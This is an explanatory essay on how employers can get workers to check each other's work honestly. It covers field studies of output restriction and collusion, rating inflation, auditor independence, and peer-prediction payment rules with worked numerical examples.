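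Managers can't always tell whether a worker is to blame for a fault, even when they know who did the work. At the egg plant, managers knew who had collected every egg but couldn't easily tell whether a fault came from the worker's carelessness or the age of his hens. The Fujian factories, where defects rose under a bonus for quantity, didn't record who had made the pieces they inspected. Checking a part when one worker hands it to the next avoids much of this difficulty because fewer people have worked on it by then.

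Continental provides the best field evidence that a shared cost can improve quality, although each employee's share was tiny. The case for small, stable teams depends more on theory, because none of these workplaces varied team size and measured quality. People who know each other well can also agree to hold output down or keep quiet about faults.

There is even less field evidence about managers who act on peer reports. The closest case is a company in Jiangxi province, China, that made medical products in two factories. In one factory, managers ranked the forewomen every week on how well they organised their teams, and paid each a monthly prize based on her rank. *Subjective Performance Evaluation in a Multi-tasking Environment* (Hu, Gall and Vlassopoulos, 2019) found that ordinary workers' productivity rose by 6% compared with the other factory. This suggests that managers can usefully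 reward work that is hard to measure. But the rankings came from managers, not colleagues, teams were not randomly assigned to the scheme, and the study didn't examine product quality.

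## When does peer monitoring fail?

Colleagues can watch each other closely without benefiting their employer. Between November 1931 and May 1932, researchers observed fourteen men who built telephone switching equipment at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, near Chicago. The men quickly noticed when somebody broke the group's own rules. They disapproved of anyone who worked too fast or told a supervisor something that could get a colleague into trouble.

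### The Bank Wiring Observation Room

*Management and the Worker* (Roethlisberger and Dickson, 1939) describes a work group in which nine wiremen connected the terminals, three soldermen fixed the wires in place and two inspectors tested the result. The company paid a group piece rate, so a fast worker's extra output raised everyone's pay a little and should have made him popular.

Yet the men firmly held that a proper day's work was about 6,600 connections, or two finished units. They called a man who did much more a "rate buster" and a man who did much less a "chiseler". Offenders faced ridicule or "binging", a hard punch on the upper arm. On good days some men reported less than they had made, and on slow days they reported more, so that their output looked steady.

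The workers' worst name for a man was "squealer", which meant he had informed on a colleague. The rule against informing probably threatened quality more than the limit on output did. A wireman who stops at 6,600 connections may have time to make them carefully, but if he can't tell a supervisor about another man's loose joint, the employer gets no peer report.

The two inspectors belonged to a separate department, which should have made them independent, but they spent all day in the same room as the men whose work they tested. The group expected them not to act like inspectors. The men accepted the one who joined in their games and conversation. The other kept his distance, and the men made his job so unpleasant that he complained to people outside the room and had to leave it. An appointed checker who works inside a close group needs its goodwill, and he may have to overlook things to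 keep it.

The sociologist Donald Roy met a similar ceiling when he worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944–45. As he describes in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), the shop paid each operator by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Experienced operators told him never to turn in more than about $1.25 an hour. On easy jobs they reached the day's limit early and idled for the rest of the shift. On jobs where the piece rate was too low to earn much above the minimum, they worked slowly and collected the 85 cents.

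Roy's second article on the shop, *Efficiency and "The Fix"* (1954), describes how set-up men, tool-crib attendants and others who served the operators helped them get around management's rules. These people were supposed to enforce some of the rules, but they had to get along with the operators every day and saw little sense in the rules.

### Was the fear of a rate cut reasonable?

Workers in both places gave much the same reason for holding back. If they earned too much, management would lower the piece rate, and they would have to work harder for the same money. Roethlisberger and Dickson doubted this explanation because none of the Hawthorne men had experienced such a cut, and attributed the limit to group sentiment. But workers can fear a cut without having experienced one, and in the depths of the Depression the men had good reason to make the work last.

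When workers hold back output for fear of a cut in their piece rate, economists call it the ratchet effect. It is hard to measure in a factory because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. For *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) therefore set up a small workplace at Texas Tech University, where participants stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. Partitions hid the participants from each other, and an experimenter counted the letters in private.

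Everyone earned 20 cents a letter in the first period. One group knew that the rate would stay the same. The others knew that it could fall to 10 cents in the second period if more than 29 letters were finished in the first. About three-quarters of people could exceed that limit when they had no reason to hold back.

| Rule for the second-period rate | Average letters, first period | Workers who made 29 or fewer |
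|---|---|---|
| Always 20 cents | 34.6 | 24% |
| Halved for a worker who exceeds 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Halved for all seven workers if four or more exceed 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Same group rule, after three minutes of private discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Workers could earn more by holding back. A worker able to make 34 letters in the first period and 44 in the second would earn $14.60 by stopping at 29 in the first period and keeping the higher rate, but $11.20 by making as many as possible in both. Under the individual threat, 36% of workers stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% of those with a guaranteed rate.

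When the rate depended on the whole group, restraint mostly disappeared. Each worker did best if she kept going while enough of the others held back. The same kind of free riding discourages workers from checking a colleague's work. Restraint partly returned when workers talked for three minutes beforehand, although nobody could see afterwards who had kept their word. The drop in average output after a discussion is statistically weak, but output clearly bunched, with 37% of workers stopping at 28 or 29.

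This helps explain why the Hawthorne men watched each other. A limit that protects a common piece rate is hard to sustain if each man can quietly exceed it. The experiment tests the motive for limiting output and the effect of talking, but not enforcement, because participants could not observe or punish anyone. It also made the threat explicit, whereas factory workers have to guess how much they can earn before management reacts. Cardella and Depew cite Clawson's history of American industry (1980), in which workers learned from experience how far their pay could safely exceed a day wage.

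Restricting output can also make workers less productive later. In the second period, workers who had faced the individual threat made 39.8 letters on average. A follow-up group that had worked freely in the first period averaged 43.6 in the second, even though it then earned only 10 cents a letter. Cardella and Depew conclude that the threatened workers got less practice because they held back, and that this lowered their later output by at least 9%. They chose a task with almost no room for bad work, so the results can't show whether people who slow down also take more care.

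Guaranteeing the piece rate is the obvious remedy, and the experiment supports it. Workers with a guaranteed rate made 18% more letters in the first period than those under the individual threat. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to get workers to believe the guarantee. Cardella and Depew point out that a firm can keep its word and still cut pay by giving the job to new workers at a lower rate, or by reclassifying it. Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, became known for promising to change a piece rate only when the method of work changed. Its long success suggests that a firm can sustain such a promise, but one unusual company is weak evidence that the promise caused the success.

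Roy's shop shows that the guarantee has to cover pay rates. Its operators had guaranteed minimum earnings, which gave them a reason to work slowly on badly paid jobs, but they had no guarantee that the rate on well-paid jobs would stay the same if they worked at full speed.

Cardella and Depew also recommend judging output by group where workers have little contact with each other, so that free riding undermines the restriction of output. That might suit people who work from home, but in a workshop the employer would have to separate workers who could notice each other's mistakes.

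### When one worker's success lowers another's pay

Some employers pay workers according to how they compare with their colleagues. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studies a British fruit farm where the pay per kilogram fell as the average productivity of everyone in the field that day rose. This protected pickers when the field was poor, but it also meant that each picker's effort lowered the others' pay.

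Suppose ten pickers each gather 5 kilograms an hour and earn £5. If one of them speeds up to 8 kilograms while the rest stay at 5, she earns £7.55 and the others drop to £4.72. If all ten speed up to 8, they each earn £5 again, so they work harder for no extra pay. The group therefore does best if everyone picks slowly, but each picker can gain by picking faster than the others.

Halfway through the season the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate, so one picker's speed no longer affected another's pay. Bandiera and colleagues found that the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under the piece rate. Under relative pay, workers had held back more when they had more friends in the field.

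Pickers may have slowed down out of kindness or because they feared how their colleagues would react. Comparing crops helps separate the two motives. Some fruit grew on low plants, where pickers could see how fast their neighbours were going, and some grew on tall, dense bushes that blocked the view. Pickers slowed down only where they could see each other, which suggests they feared their colleagues' reactions, since anyone acting purely out of kindness would have slowed down among the bushes too.

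All the pickers changed pay schemes on the same date, so ripening fruit or the pickers' growing experience could explain some of the rise. The difference between crops is harder to explain this way. The main results are about kilograms picked, not the condition of the fruit, but they show that being able to see each other's work can help workers enforce restraint on each other.

Relative pay can also distort judgements of quality. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) paid people to prepare letters and envelopes by hand, then had them count and grade each other's work. When a prize went to whoever had the best result, participants marked their rivals down, and they worked less hard because they expected their rivals to do the same. Reviewers in a contest have a reason to invent faults, whereas the danger in a shared-pay team is that they will be too lenient.

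The remedy in both cases is to stop making one worker's pay depend on another's result. The fruit farm's experience is good evidence for this, although the manager then has to set the rate per kilogram himself. If he bases tomorrow's rate on how fast people picked today, he brings back the ratchet effect. If an employer still wants to rank workers, someone outside the ranking should grade their work.

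### Copying among the almanac computers

Copying is tempting when the employer judges the work by whether two people's results agree. George Airy's practice of paying two people to do each calculation dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Nevil Maskelyne, an earlier Astronomer Royal, used it for the navigation tables in the *Nautical Almanac* and employed a "comparer" to check the two results.

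*How Computers Get It Wrong* (Tony Mann, 2013) reports that the comparer once found no differences between the figures sent in by Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins. Maskelyne thought that two people working separately were bound to make a few mistakes, so he concluded that they had done the calculations only once between them and dismissed them both.

The strength of his reasoning depends on the number of calculations and the error rate. If two honest computers each make 1,000 entries and get 1% of them wrong, they should make about 20 mistakes between them, and the chance that neither makes any is about one in 500 million. If the error rate is only 0.1%, both will have a perfect sheet about 14% of the time, and it would be unfair to dismiss them for it. An identical wrong answer is better evidence of copying than two perfect sheets, unless both computers used the same faulty table.

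*Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes tables calculated up to ten years in advance, so a copied mistake could have gone unnoticed for years until a ship's navigator relied on it.

After the dismissals, Mann says, Maskelyne made sure that the two people who did the same calculation lived in different parts of the country and didn't know each other's identity. This made copying much harder. The story provides no evidence about whether the tables had fewer errors afterwards.

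Distance also reduced what Maskelyne knew about his workforce. He paid John Edwards for six months' worth of calculations for each almanac from 1773 until Edwards died in 1784. According to the website Scientific Women, Edwards's wife, Mary, had done most of them, which emerged only when she wrote to ask for work after his death. The arrangement apparently worked well, but a dishonest computer could have used the same distance to hand the work to somebody less able.

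The computers and comparers also did not always remain separate groups. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, when the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, Edwards took over the comparing of six months of tables while still calculating six months for each almanac. A skilled computer was the natural replacement, but an employer who gives one person both jobs has to make sure that she never compares her own figures.

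Engineers still use Maskelyne's method. Mann gives the example of an airliner with up to five flight computers, programmed by different teams, which settle disagreements by majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as such systems assume. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program without collaborating, then ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

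Separating workers prevents them from copying each other, but they can still make the same errors independently, as can AI systems trained on similar material. An employer can reduce these shared errors by choosing people with different training or asking them to use different methods. The employer can also mix in a few calculations with known answers. Workers who copy each other will make the same mistakes on these too, but the employer can catch them by checking the answers.

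### Ratings that only go up

Reviewers can also agree because they all say everything is excellent. On online labour platforms, a freelancer can lose future work because of a bad rating, and may respond by complaining, refusing to finish a job or leaving a bad rating in return. The person who gave the rating gains almost nothing by being honest.

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2018) studied several years of ratings that clients gave to freelancers on one large platform. The share with the full five stars rose from about a third to more than four-fifths. Better work does not seem to fully explain the increase, because the platform also began asking clients for private feedback, which the freelancer would not see, and those scores did not rise in the same way. Some clients who privately said they would not hire the freelancer again still left a high public rating. When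 the platform later began using the private scores to produce a public one, the private scores started to inflate as well.

Filippas and colleagues attribute rising ratings to clients' reluctance to harm the freelancer. As ratings rise, a four-star rating starts to seem insulting, so clients become more reluctant to give one.

Rating inflation makes ratings much less informative, even when good work still gets slightly better marks. Suppose that one freelancer in five does poor work. If 95% of the good freelancers and 80% of the poor ones have five stars, a client who hires a five-star freelancer has a 17% chance of getting a poor one, compared with 20% when choosing at random. If only 20% of the poor ones had five stars, the risk would be 5%.

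These ratings came from clients, and peers may feel more pressure to be lenient. A client can avoid a freelancer he has criticised, but a machinist has to sit beside the colleague whose seams she marked down, and that colleague may grade her seams next week.

If ratings stay hidden until both sides have submitted them, neither side can answer a bad rating with another. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in which Airbnb tested this on its hosts and guests. People retaliated less and average ratings fell. Removing the fear of retaliation made reviews more honest, but not informative enough to change what people booked or noticeably help guests avoid bad listings.

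In *Crowd Guilds* (2017), Whiting, Gamage and colleagues organised online workers into guilds whose members assessed each other's work without either side knowing who the other was. In a two-week field experiment, the resulting reputations matched the workers' measured quality more closely than ordinary platform ratings did. Members also shared an interest in their guild's reputation, so anonymity may not be the only reason for the closer match.

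Anonymity works less well in small groups. In a team of four, a worker can often guess who criticised her from the wording or subject of the complaint. Anonymity also protects careless or spiteful reviewers, unless the employer keeps a private record of who wrote each review and spot-checks the reviews. Rewarding reviewers simply for agreeing with each other would make matters worse, since the easiest way to agree is to give everyone five stars. Discouraging this requires more elaborate payment rules.

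### Defects that only the customer will find

A team on shared pay may have reason to hide bad work. Suppose an employer pays three machinists a joint £12 for each pair of gloves that passes inspection, and one of them notices that a finished pair has weak thread, a flaw the inspector can't see. Resewing the gloves would take £3 worth of working time, and telling the employer would lose the team the whole £12. If she keeps quiet, the team loses nothing, but the customer's gloves fall apart in a month.

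In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole analysed a supervisor who can hide a worker's failings in return for a bribe. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for reporting a fault than the worker would pay to have it hidden. A group piece rate is supposed to make workers check each other's work better, but it can also reward them for hiding faults, even without a bribe. If three machinists share their pay equally, one who finds a weak thread receives a third of whatever the team gains by hiding it.

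*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) describes an American aircraft plant where this kind of silence had become routine. Workers there had to fasten bolts into nuts that sometimes didn't line up. The proper remedy was to take the assembly apart, which was slow. A worker could instead use a tap, a hard steel tool that cut a new thread through the nut so that the bolt would fit. This weakened the nut's grip, and the weakness couldn't be seen from the outside of the finished wing.

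The factory could dismiss a worker just for owning a tap, but about half of those who had a use for one at work owned one. Experienced workers taught newcomers how to use it discreetly, foremen tolerated it when production was behind, and the plant's own inspectors mostly ignored it. Workers warned each other when inspectors from the Air Force, the customer, came through. Many of these people understood the danger, and they monitored each other to keep the practice limited and hidden, criticising colleagues who used the tap too often or too openly.

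This was an observer's account of one plant, with no count of how many bolts failed, but it suggests that adding checkers won't help if the new ones face the same production targets and depend on the same people.

Delayed payment is the most direct way to deter hidden defects. The employer holds back part of the team's pay and deducts from it when a customer returns a faulty item. If the employer can trace 30% of weak threads to the team that sewed them, the deduction must be more than £10 to make a £3 repair worthwhile for the team. If half of the team will have left by then and can't be charged, the deduction must be more than £20.

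Heavy deductions can backfire when the team can't repair the fault. With a £20 deduction and a 30% chance of being traced, a pair of gloves with hidden damage is still worth £6 to the team on average. If the employer pays nothing for a pair the team admits is faulty, the team will ship it. To prevent this, the employer would have to pay more than £6 for each pair reported as faulty, but not so much that the team stops caring whether the gloves are good.

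Lincoln Electric applied a version of delayed payment by tracing faulty machines back to the worker responsible, who had to repair them in his own time. The company's reputation for quality is consistent with the theory, but its many other unusual policies could also explain it. The evidence for delayed payment is therefore much weaker than the evidence for guaranteeing piece rates or abandoning relative pay.

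A stronger experiment supports making checkers' pay independent of the people they check. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

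In one experiment, auditors who were randomly assigned to plants, paid an independent fee and checked by repeat measurements reported far fewer false passes, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The auditors weren't the plants' peers, but they had been free to report truthfully before and began to do so once their income no longer depended on the plants they audited.

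Rotating checkers can discourage collusion by breaking up the relationships it depends on. Two people who check each other's work every week can trade favours, but a checker who moves on next month may not be around to have a favour returned. In the laboratory bribery game reported in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004), constantly changing the pairs led to smaller bribes and fewer harmful decisions than keeping them fixed. However, participants in the game did not need any experience of each other's work, and rotation can lose knowledge that real checkers use. A machinist who has sat beside the same colleague for a year knows which seams he tends to rush, and her replacement would have to learn this.

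## Can honest reports be rewarded when no one can verify them?

Suppose a glove company pays reviewers to pick out pairs with weak thread, but nobody at the company can tell whether the reviewers are right. The company can only compare different reviewers' reports on the same pair. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for rules that set the payment for a report by its statistical relation to other reports, without requiring the payer to know the truth.

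The following example runs through the whole section. One item in ten is bad, and each reviewer who looks at an item judges it correctly 80% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. A reviewer sees "bad" on 26% of items, made up of 8% that really are bad and 18% that are good. When she sees "bad", there is therefore only a 31% chance that she is right. The chance that a colleague looking at the same item also sees "bad" is

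(0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) / 0.26 = 0.38

### Why a reward for agreement fails

If the principal pays £1 whenever two reviewers agree, a reviewer who has seen "bad" expects 38p for saying so and 62p for saying "good". She does better by hiding what she saw, even if her colleague is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would give her a reason to hide her own bad experience.

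Agreement on "good" is weaker evidence than agreement on "bad" because it happens more often by chance. The principal can correct for this by dividing each £1 payment by the report's frequency. Two reviewers who agree on "bad" then receive £1/0.26, or £3.85 each, while two who agree on "good" receive £1/0.74, or £1.35 each.

| What she saw | Average pay for saying "bad" | Average pay for saying "good" |
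|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | £1.48 | £0.83 |
| "Good" | £0.83 | £1.06 |

Reporting honestly is now the better choice in both cases, provided that the colleague is honest too. The principal doesn't need exact figures. In this example, the rule works as long as he believes that "bad" turns up on between 22% and 38% of items.

The payments can still reward a false report when a reviewer knows more than the principal. If she recognises the work of an excellent machinist, whose gloves are bad only 2% of the time, she will expect a colleague to say "bad" only 25% of the time, even after a pair looks bad to her, so she earns more by saying "good". Miller and colleagues suggest letting reviewers state such beliefs before they see the item, so that the payments can take them into account.

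### Turning a report into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2005) applies the same principle to any number of possible reports. The principal converts each report into a forecast of what a particular colleague will say. In the example, the forecast chance that the colleague will say "bad" is 38% after a report of "bad" and 22% after a report of "good". The principal then scores the forecast against what the colleague said.

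The principal needs a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect the best score when the forecast matches what they believe. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A reviewer who sees "bad" expects a score of −0.67 if she reports "bad" and −0.74 if she reports "good". One who sees "good" expects −0.52 if she reports "good" and −0.59 if she reports "bad". The scores are negative, but the principal can add a constant to every payment without changing anyone's incentives. The reviewer doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but she has to trust the principal to do it correctly.

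Payments must also encourage reviewers to look at the items, as well as to report honestly. At the news site Slashdot, staff noticed some volunteers rating comments faster than anybody could have read them. Under the divided payment, a reviewer with honest colleagues averages £1 an item if she reports at random and £1.17 if she looks. If she values the effort of looking at £1, the principal has to multiply every payment by about six to make looking worthwhile. She then earns £6 an item for reporting at random and £7 for looking, so the principal pays £7 for effort she values at £1.

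He could instead have other people rate the ratings, as Slashdot's "meta-moderators" did. Miller and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the meta-moderators too.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Both rules require the principal to know how often reviewers see "bad". Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes that requirement by asking each reviewer what she saw and what share of the other reviewers will say "bad". An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

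Suppose hundreds of honest reviewers judge the same item. Those who saw "bad" predict that 38% of reviewers will say "bad", and those who saw "good" predict 22%. If the item is bad, 80% say "bad", while the average prediction (a geometric mean) is 34%, so each "bad" answer scores ln(0.80/0.34), or 0.85. If the item is good, 20% say "bad" against an average prediction of 24%, and the score is −0.19. A reviewer who saw "bad" gives the item a 31% chance of being bad, so she expects to score 0.13 if she says "bad" and −0.31 if she says "good". A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

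The method suits opinion surveys better than quality control. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that the method's guarantee depends on the number of reviewers per item growing without limit. Few employers could afford even ten reviewers per item. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups, but reviewers can earn the largest possible reward by all giving the same answer every time.

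### Agreeing without looking

The divided payment has the same flaw. If everyone agrees to say "bad" about every item, each reviewer earns £3.85 an item without examining it, compared with an average of £1.17 for honest work. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, because a reviewer who says "good" matches no one and earns nothing. Even if they all say "good", they each earn £1.35, still more than for honest work. Under the logarithmic score, reviewers who all say "good" every time score −0.24 an item, which is higher than the −0.56 for honesty.

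Game theorists call such an outcome an uninformative equilibrium. Reviewers may reach one without discussing it, because "good" is an obvious default. How common five-star ratings are on freelance platforms suggests this.

Miller and colleagues propose choosing each reviewer's comparison partner at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two friends to coordinate. They also show how to have reviewers pay one another's rewards, so that the payments always add up to zero and the reviewers can't make money by all colluding. But the group can still gain by agreeing not to examine the work, because honest reviewers also average zero and skipping the examination saves effort.

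Dasgupta and Ghosh found a better defence, which relies on reviewers judging many items. A reviewer gains a point if she and a colleague give the same report on an item they have both judged. She loses a point if her report on a second item matches the colleague's report on an unrelated third one. Reports on different items can match only by luck, so the deduction offsets, on average, the points she would gain from lucky matches.

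In the example, two honest reviewers agree on 68% of the items they share and would match on 61.5% of unrelated ones. Each reviewer's average score is the difference, 0.065 points an item. If everyone says "bad" every time, they match on all shared and unrelated items and score zero. Someone who guesses at random also averages zero.

The rule also rewards honesty on each item, because every report counts once in the match and once in a deduction. A reviewer who sees "bad" and reports it has a 38.5% chance of a match and a 26% chance of a deduction, so she gains 0.125 on average. If she reports "good" instead, the chances are 61.5% and 74%, and she loses 0.125 on average. When she sees "good", she gains an average of 0.044 by reporting it and loses 0.044 by lying.

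These rewards are small, and they shrink as faults become rare. If a is a reviewer's accuracy and b is the share of bad items, honest work earns

2 × (2a − 1)² × b × (1 − b)

points an item. (The paper's formula omits the 2, which doesn't affect its argument.) To make £1 of effort worthwhile, a point must be worth about £15 when one item in ten is bad, and about £140 when one in a hundred is. On some items the reviewer would then owe the principal that much. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one point to every payment ensures that nobody ever owes money, but at £15 a point this raises the average payment to more than £16 an item.

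Under their assumptions, honest effort is the equilibrium that pays every reviewer the most. They assume that each reviewer judges at least two items, does not know who else is judging those items, and cannot learn anything about an item without effort.

### The trouble with serial numbers

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, reviewers can earn more by reading a glove's serial number than by inspecting its seams. Suppose they all report "bad" when the number is even and "good" when it is odd. Their reports on the same glove always match, while their reports on different gloves match only half the time. Each reviewer then earns 0.5 points a glove, nearly eight times as much as for honest work.

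This is the central objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). They had in mind students who grade each other's essays and can see length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance. The table compares four ways of behaving under the rules described so far and under a version of the divided payment that uses the actual frequency of each report in the batch. Gao and colleagues credit this version to Faltings and others.

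| Payment rule | Honest work | All say "good" | All say "bad" | All follow the serial number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by expected frequency | 1.17 | 1.35 | 3.85 | 2.60 |
| Divided by actual frequency | 1.17 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.56 | −0.24 | −0.96 | −0.60 |
| Agreement minus luck | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every row, at least one way of avoiding the work pays better than doing it. Gao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any rule that relies only on reviewers' reports and doesn't require the principal to know the reports' statistical pattern in advance. Such a rule bases payment on patterns of agreement, regardless of what produced them. If a cue that takes no effort to observe happens to produce the same pattern as careful inspection, reviewers who use it earn the same pay for less work.

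The theorem shows that such cues could exist for any rule, but it doesn't show that real reviewers will find and use one. Strangers who can't communicate would have trouble settling on serial numbers as a cue, but they might settle on essay length without trying, because long essays look good to most people.

### Honest reviewers with the same blind spot

Reviewers who do their best can also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all take a harmless crease for a fault. If each is still right 80% of the time but they share every mistake, they agree on every item, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.385 points each, six times what it gives reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated. A principal who took high rewards as a sign of good reviewing would prefer this group, even though he would learn no more from several of its members' reports than from one.

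The reverse problem affects a reviewer who sees what others miss. If she can feel a weak thread while her colleagues judge only the seams, and the two faults are unrelated, her reports on thread will match theirs only by chance. Those reports will earn her nothing on average, and she could earn more by reporting on seams as they do. Miller and colleagues compare this to an economic model of yes-men, employees who tell the boss what they expect the boss to think. They recommend asking for a separate report on each aspect of quality, such as the food, decor and service in a restaurant. This helps only if the other reviewers can judge thread when asked.

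Peer prediction therefore works least well for hidden faults that only a few practitioners can recognise, and is more promising for faults that most reviewers could find with effort.

### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

An expert who judges some of the items independently can disrupt an agreement among monitors to give uninformative reports. The principal can then pay monitors according to the expert's verdict on the items the expert checks. For the remaining items, Gao and colleagues argue that he would usually do better to pay a flat amount than to use peer prediction, which bases pay on a comparison with colleagues' reports.

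To see why, suppose that a careful look takes a reviewer effort worth 1 point and that each match now counts for 100 points. The expert is always right, and the principal also deducts lucky matches when comparing a reviewer with the expert. An honest reviewer agrees with the expert on 80% of checked items and would match on 69% of unrelated ones, so she earns 10.8 points on each checked item, whereas she would earn nothing on it by following the serial number.

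With flat pay on unchecked items, she takes care if 10.8 points multiplied by the chance of a check exceeds the 1 point of effort, so the expert has to check just over 9% of items. This holds whatever her colleagues do, since their reports no longer affect her pay.

If the principal instead uses peer prediction on the unchecked items, honest reviewers earn 6.5 points on each, while reviewers who follow the serial number earn 50. Honesty earns more overall only if the expert checks at least about 82% of items. Smaller peer-prediction rewards would lower that threshold, but only removing them would lower it to 9%.

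Gao and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions, peer prediction never reduces the number of spot checks needed to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. The proof covers all the rules of this type that they knew of. The result holds because peer prediction adds to the reward for coordinating on a cue, and the spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well.

Dasgupta and Ghosh reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people, and proved that under their rule, even a tiny chance that one of an item's reviewers is trustworthy makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. The papers differ mainly over what a lazy reviewer knows. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model she can only guess, while in Gao and colleagues' model she can see a cue that everyone else sees too.

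The choice also depends on how much the principal fears that reviewers will coordinate. In the example, if each reviewer trusts her colleagues to be honest, peer prediction makes careful work worth 6.5 points without any checks, and the work takes 1 point of effort. Spot checks are safer because they don't rely on that trust, but they need an expert whose judgement is sound on average. Where only another practitioner can judge the work, the expert may overlook the same things the reviewers do.

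Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the principal nothing, as with marks or points on a website, and that the expert chooses items regardless of what reviewers have said about them. They suggest that fewer checks might be needed without the second assumption. A principal could, for example, send the expert to any batch whose reports look suspiciously uniform.

Arranging reviewers in layers is another way to make limited expert time go further. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which experts check the students in the top layer, and peer prediction gives each lower layer its incentives. When the top layer reports honestly, students in the next layer do best by reporting honestly too, and the same holds for each layer below. The scheme requires every student to know which layer she is in.

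### Planted errors

A principal can test reviewers by slipping items with known answers into the pile. If he plants five bad items, a reviewer who approves everything misses all five. He can't require a reviewer to catch all five, because an honest one who is right 80% of the time will do so only a third of the time. If he requires at least three, she passes 94% of the time, while someone who flags a random quarter of the pile passes 10% of the time. He also needs to plant some good items, or a reviewer could pass by flagging everything.

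Planted errors measure how many faults reviewers miss, which peer prediction can't do. However, they test only for the kinds of fault the principal thought to plant. If the principal plants only crooked seams, the results won't show whether reviewers notice weak thread. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors.

The rock band Van Halen used a similar planted test. Its contract with concert venues contained hundreds of technical requirements, and one clause demanded a bowl of M&M's with all the brown ones removed. According to the band's singer, a brown M&M backstage meant that the venue hadn't read the contract carefully and that somebody should check the whole production. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) uses the story to illustrate how a small check can stand in for a large one.

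They also show why planted items can be an expensive way to check hired workers. Suppose two workers review ten items each, and two of each worker's items are planted. The principal pays for twenty reviews and learns about sixteen new items. If he instead gives both workers the same two unknown items, he can test them just as strictly by comparing their answers, and he learns about eighteen. This assumes that the workers don't coordinate, and the proportional saving shrinks as jobs get larger.

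### Hiring a second worker

Bohren and Kravitz mainly ask how often an employer should duplicate work when it can't verify the work, will never hire the worker again, and can't fine him. In their example, an auction website hires workers to check whether uploaded images are obscene. Viewing an image costs a worker 2 cents of effort and always reveals the answer, and 5% of images are obscene. If the firm could see whether workers had looked, it would pay 2 cents an image.

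If it can't, a worker who approves an image without looking will agree with an honest colleague 95% of the time. Looking raises his chance of being paid by only five percentage points, so the wage has to be at least 40 cents. The firm also has to hire two people per image, which brings its cost to 80 cents.

It can save most of this by bundling, which means giving each worker several images and paying him for the whole job only if he never disagrees with a second worker. The wage needed for each image is then

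c / (1 − [(1 − q + 2qπ)/(1 + q)]^J)

where c is the cost of looking, q is the chance that the firm hires a second worker for an image, π is the share of images with the commonest answer, and J is the number of images in the job. The square bracket is the chance that a worker gets away with not looking at one image. Raising it to the power J gives the chance of getting away with it every time. The table shows the cheapest combination for jobs of different sizes.

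| Images per job | Share given to a second worker | Firm's cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80 cents |
| 10 | about 80% | just under 10 cents |
| 100 | about 28% | about 2.9 cents |

Bohren and Kravitz find no benefit in appointing some workers as specialist monitors. A worker who knew a colleague would always duplicate his work on the images would accept less pay, but one who knew this would seldom happen would demand more, and the extra pay would outweigh the saving. It is cheaper to keep everyone uncertain and let the workers monitor each other.

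Bohren and Kravitz give the British Admiralty as a historical parallel. It required a ship's lieutenants and masters to keep separate journals of the captain's conduct, then compared the journals when the ship returned. Men who had spent months at sea together had plenty of time to agree on a story, and the theory has the same weakness. Two image checkers who both approve everything never disagree, so the firm pays them in full. The contract makes careful work the best choice for a worker who expects others to be careful, but it doesn't rule out everyone approving everything.

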